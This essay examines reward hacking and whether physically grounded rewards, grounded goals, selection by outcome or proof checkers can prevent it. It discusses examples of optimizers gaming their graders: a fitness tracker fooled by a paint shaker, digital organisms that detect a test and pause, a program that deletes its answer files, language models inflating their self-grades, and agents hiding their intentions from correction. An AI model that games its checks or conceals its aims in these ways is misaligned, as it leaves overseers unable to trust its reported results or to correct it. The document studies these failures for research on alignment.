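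The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the checks are independent. If both miss the same cheats, the second adds nothing and the score stays at 0.7. Training makes this worse because it reinforces the cheats that get through, so a check that catches 30% at the start may catch far fewer later.

The benchmarks offer some evidence that different kinds of check catch different failures. Incident-Arena requires a repair to pass two sets of checks, one on whether the service has recovered and one on whether the repair is safe and lasting. In 1,236 of 3,000 trials, the repair passed one set and failed the other. In OWE-Bench, 30 of the 38 trials with exploit attempts had already scored zero when reviewers removed the rewards from the other eight. But neither benchmark involved training agents against its checks, so this evidence doesn't answer the critics' main point.

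Rare audits with large penalties can also remove the advantage of cheating. If developers audit 5% of runs and give any cheat they find a score of −10, a cheat that would otherwise always succeed has an expected score of 0.45. But this works only if the auditor seldom accuses honest agents. Fu and colleagues had four language models judge the same 2,272 trials for signs of reward hacking, and the share they flagged ranged from 15% for Claude Opus 5 to 68% for GPT-6 Astra. The judges agreed more about which trials looked worse than about how bad a trial had to look to be flagged. If an auditor wrongly flagged 68% of the honest runs it examined, honest work would have an expected score of about 0.24, and cheating would again score higher on average.

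Adding checks also helps little when a task is impossible, because honest work scores 0 and any cheat with a positive expected score is worth trying. Fu and colleagues noticed that reward hacking was especially common in badly built environments. One proposal is to let agents report that a task is impossible and have a separate judge check the claim, which is easy when, for example, a file is missing. Agents might also use these reports to avoid tasks that are merely difficult, so under the proposal they would estimate how likely each report is to be upheld and be scored on the accuracy of that estimate.

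## Whether a physically grounded objective escapes the problem

Auditors and overseers make mistakes, so some people hope to replace judgement with physics. A physically grounded objective ties success to a physical fact or process instead of anyone's opinion of the agent's work. The phrase has no standard definition and could mean at least three things:

- Grounded reward: the agent's reward comes from physical measurements, such as a heart rate.
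- Grounded goal: the agent cares about a physical quantity itself, whatever any instrument reads.
- Selection by outcome: nothing measures success, and whatever survives and spreads has succeeded, as in natural selection.

### Rewards from measurements

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose grounded rewards, which are based on what happens after an agent acts. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. With grounded rewards, a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and a science agent from measured carbon dioxide levels.

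A grounded reward can still come from a person. If someone eats a cake and reports that it was tasty, Silver and Sutton count the report as grounded because it measures an effect of the recipe. An expert's opinion based only on the recipe would not count. MONA takes the opposite approach, since its overseers must not base their approval on what an action led to. Silver and Sutton see strategies that people don't understand as a source of progress, while MONA's developers see them as a danger.

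Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that measured rewards are as easy to game as any others. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve their fitness, and the reward depends partly on the steps that a wearable tracker counts. The agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. At one point per thousand steps, a user who walks 8,000 steps a day earns the agent 8 points a day, while a shaker that registers two steps a second earns it about 173.

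The paint shaker feeds the tracker false inputs. Byrnes also imagines an agent that forces the user to exercise endlessly, or drugs them so they sleep longer. In those cases the tracker's readings are accurate, but the objective is flawed. An agent rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner, which corrupts the grader's judgement or the record. A sensor is therefore a grader like any other, and the five-premise argument applies to it in full.

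### A circuit that became a radio

Physical measurements do prevent one kind of cheating, exploiting errors in a simulation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and vary the best-scoring candidates. One algorithm searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and put all the atoms at the same point in space. The energy model had not ruled this out, but no laboratory experiment could produce it. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding an agent for materials that a simulator rates as strong, which would bring this problem back.

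A test on real hardware can still reward the wrong thing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, from ten transistors. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. A computer built each candidate circuit on a board with programmable switches and measured its output 20 times over two milliseconds. Ten of the 20 evolutionary runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target.

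Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The scoring formula was partly at fault, because it rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. Layzell had added this reward because the search made no progress without it.

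The instruments in this experiment worked correctly, and the signals were physically real. But the designers wanted a circuit that made its own signal, and their measurements could not show where a signal came from. Even some of the genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton accept that no single measurement can express everything a user wants. They suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and chooses which measurements to reward. This network would learn from how satisfied the user is. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause distress, the reward would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise each other's goals when they notice someone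 gaming those goals, and admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Byrnes answers that the user's satisfaction is another measurement that an agent could raise by force or manipulation. He also doubts that choosing among measurements helps. He imagines a reward with 100 adjustable weights for signals such as profits or the user's body mass index. He calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit" because every setting would make a powerful agent dangerous.

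When an agent misbehaves, developers already stop it, change its reward and train it again. This works for less capable agents, and Byrnes expects it to keep working for a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. Silver and Sutton point out that learning from the physical world takes time, since even a well-designed drug needs trials. The delay would give people longer to notice a bad reward, but it would help less against an agent that conceals its aims.

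In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that such failures are likely because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. This argument is less convincing when the reward comes from a neural network, which could include a language model that understands "improve my fitness" well enough to reject the paint shaker. But then the language model's judgement, rather than the physical measurement, would be preventing the cheat. Developers would again depend on a learned grader, with errors that optimization can find.

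### Goals about the quantity itself

An agent that cared about its user's walking would have no reason to fake steps with a paint shaker. This is the appeal of a grounded goal, such as valuing diamonds, the goal of Turner's proposed agent. Physical quantities seem well suited to such goals because physics defines temperature or mass far more exactly than anyone can define a good summary.

But a textbook definition doesn't determine what a trained network's goal refers to. Suppose an agent controls a heater and is rewarded when a wall thermometer reads 20 degrees. It might learn the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, keeping the air around the thermometer at 20 degrees, or making the thermometer read "20". As with Cohen's magic box and camera, all three goals fit the agent's experience while the thermometer is accurate. Adding more instruments makes the unwanted goals more complicated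 but doesn't rule them out.

The order in which an agent learns might fix what its goal refers to. In the agents Byrnes studies, a learned value function judges each plan in advance, and the reward corrects that function only after the agent has acted. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, to bring their rewards into line with their values. Similarly, an agent that had come to value a warm room might refuse to warm only the thermometer.

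The comparison with drugs supports the view that learning from reward can produce goals that aren't about reward, but it gives designers little help in choosing those goals. Byrnes treats the drug example as goal misgeneralization, in which a learner ends up pursuing something other than what its reward function rewards. People approve of the result because they see it from the learner's side, but a designer who wanted the agent to pursue its reward would consider it a failure.

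Critics also doubt that an agent's goal would stay fixed on the room as the agent became more intelligent. A simple agent might be satisfied with a picture of a thermometer reading 20, a smarter one would want the real reading, and an even smarter one might trace the wire from the thermometer to its own reward. Defenders reply that an agent could understand the wire without wanting to tamper with it, and that an agent that was still learning would lose interest in the picture because it brought no reward.

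Critics suggest that the goal could come from a process outside the agent's own learning. People fear heights without falling first, because evolution supplied the fear. A language model might similarly acquire some concern for real outcomes by imitating people who have it. Designers would then have to find a source that already has the right concern, and check that later training preserves it.

A goal can refer to the physical world rather than to a measurement of it and still be the wrong goal. An agent that wanted as little carbon dioxide in the atmosphere as possible would gain nothing by faking the readings, but plants need carbon dioxide to live, and the agent would have no reason to leave them any. A grounded goal could solve the tampering problem, but the designers would still have to choose a quantity that expresses what they want.

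### Selection without a grader

Evolutionary algorithms use a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020), a literature review, notes that nature has no such objective function. Some organisms leave more descendants than others, and their heritable traits become more common. Biologists also use the term fitness, which *Concepts of Fitness and Selection* interprets as a measure of how intense selection is, so the basic theory of evolution can be stated without it. Philosophers still dispute whether differences in fitness belong in the definition of natural selection (Jeler, *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*), but neither definition requires anything in nature to calculate a score.

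Natural selection can't be gamed because it doesn't rely on evidence that could be falsified or a record that could be overwritten. An organism can't spread its genes by merely appearing to have offspring. A cuckoo has real offspring, even though it deceives other birds into raising them by exploiting their urge to feed whatever is in their nest.

That urge is one of the drives that selection produces, and these drives can be fooled. Hunger, pain and sexual desire respond to cues that accompanied survival and reproduction in the past. Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children, and addictive drugs produce a feeling of reward without the benefits that usually come with it. A heritable trait that makes people have fewer children will still tend to become rarer, however satisfied those people are. An AI produced by a similar process might also have internal drives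 that could be satisfied by something other than what the process selected for.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria added a grader to such a process. He was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster so that he could see how they coped with harmful mutations. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

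Copying rates stayed level for a time, then began to rise again because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and, if it passed, could benefit from the task afterwards.

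Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. He could do this because the organisms lived inside a computer that recorded every copy, but the designers of a health assistant have no comparable record of their user's health.

Selection by outcome also doesn't let designers choose the target. Suppose developers let copies of an agent earn money, and each copy spends everything it earns on running more copies. For each dollar spent on computing, honest copies earn \$1.05, while copies that bill for work they haven't done earn \$1.20. If the two kinds start out equally common, the dishonest copies outnumber the honest ones by almost 800 to one after 50 rounds. The process only ever favoured the copies that multiplied fastest, so this result is not a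 malfunction. The developers could delete the dishonest copies, but they would need a grader to identify them.

### Board games and machine-checked proofs

Some graders are nearly impossible to game even though they have no link to physical measurements. Silver and Sutton describe the board games that AI systems have mastered, such as chess, as closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward.

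The software around a game can still have faults. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, produced with an evolutionary algorithm, won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited.

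Machine-checked proofs extend this kind of reliability to a much wider range of problems. A proof checker is a program that takes a claim and a proposed proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. Unlike a test suite, which tries a few cases, it checks the whole proof. If the checker is sound, it will never accept a false proof, however many an agent submits. Searching harder therefore makes a valid proof easier to find, without the eventual decline in true performance that occurs with learned reward models.

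Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, far more than human raters could ever have checked. They say it was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

For the login page, developers could require a proof that the code refuses every entry except the right password. This would rule out the single-space cheat, but the proof would cover only what the theorem describes. If the theorem doesn't mention the link for resetting a forgotten password, the agent could leave that link open to anyone and still supply a valid proof.

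Someone also has to write the theorem correctly. In Lean, a widely used proof language, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone thinking of ordinary arithmetic might write that $a - b + b = a$ for all natural numbers. In Lean this is false, because 3 − 5 + 5 is 5, and an agent could earn full marks by refuting it. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since any conclusion follows from them. The checker can't detect such mistakes because it has no access to what the person meant.

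The checker runs on a physical computer, so an agent that could reach the file of results could record a proof as accepted. Lehman and colleagues report a comparable failure in a system that evolved repairs for faulty programs. The system scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted those files, and the scoring software then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

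Proofs are easier to protect than most kinds of work. Developers can keep the trusted part of the checker small, and run the same proof through an independently written checker on another machine. They can also repeat the check years later, whereas nobody can remeasure how far a user walked last month. The main remaining problem is specifying the right theorem, and people can examine the theorem before training begins.

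### An agent that grades itself

A model that decides its own score is at the opposite extreme from a proof checker. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this arrangement in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a study supported by the UK AI Security Institute. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines the reward |
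|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. Each training run used a basic policy gradient method for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary's.

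Africa and Ting first prove when an agent should prefer manipulation. Suppose one action, $a_w$, always produces the maximum reward of 1, while any honest action $a$ produces at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. If $Q^*$ is the expected discounted return from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards, then

$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \geq 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

An agent that acts honestly immediately receives at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ less reward than one that manipulates its reward. It can't make up the difference later, because the manipulating agent already receives the maximum at every step. If honest work earns 0.2, the agent gives up at least 0.8 with each honest action.

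The summarization results followed this pattern. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while giving itself inflated grades. This is compatible with the theory, because a model that can always give itself full marks has no incentive to do the task either well or badly.

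On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their external scores by about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grade didn't count, and by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition, where the grade was the reward. Making the grade the reward therefore added about 0.37. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence, but some of it may come from comparing different scales. A good summary can use different words from the reference, so a model could reasonably give it a high grade even when its ROUGE score was low.

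On film reviews, the gap in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting conclude that wireheading is worst on ambiguous tasks such as summarization. Their measure of inflation weakens this comparison, because a model that gets 80% of its answers right can't overstate its accuracy by more than 0.20. A small gap may therefore mean only that the task was easy.

The researchers in this study had connected the grades to the reward, so the models didn't break into anything. The results show that even small models quickly learn to use such a connection. This matters because developers already use self-evaluation in training. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model's criticisms of its own answers help produce its training data. Separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation, but Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate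 their grades to influence whether developers deploy them.
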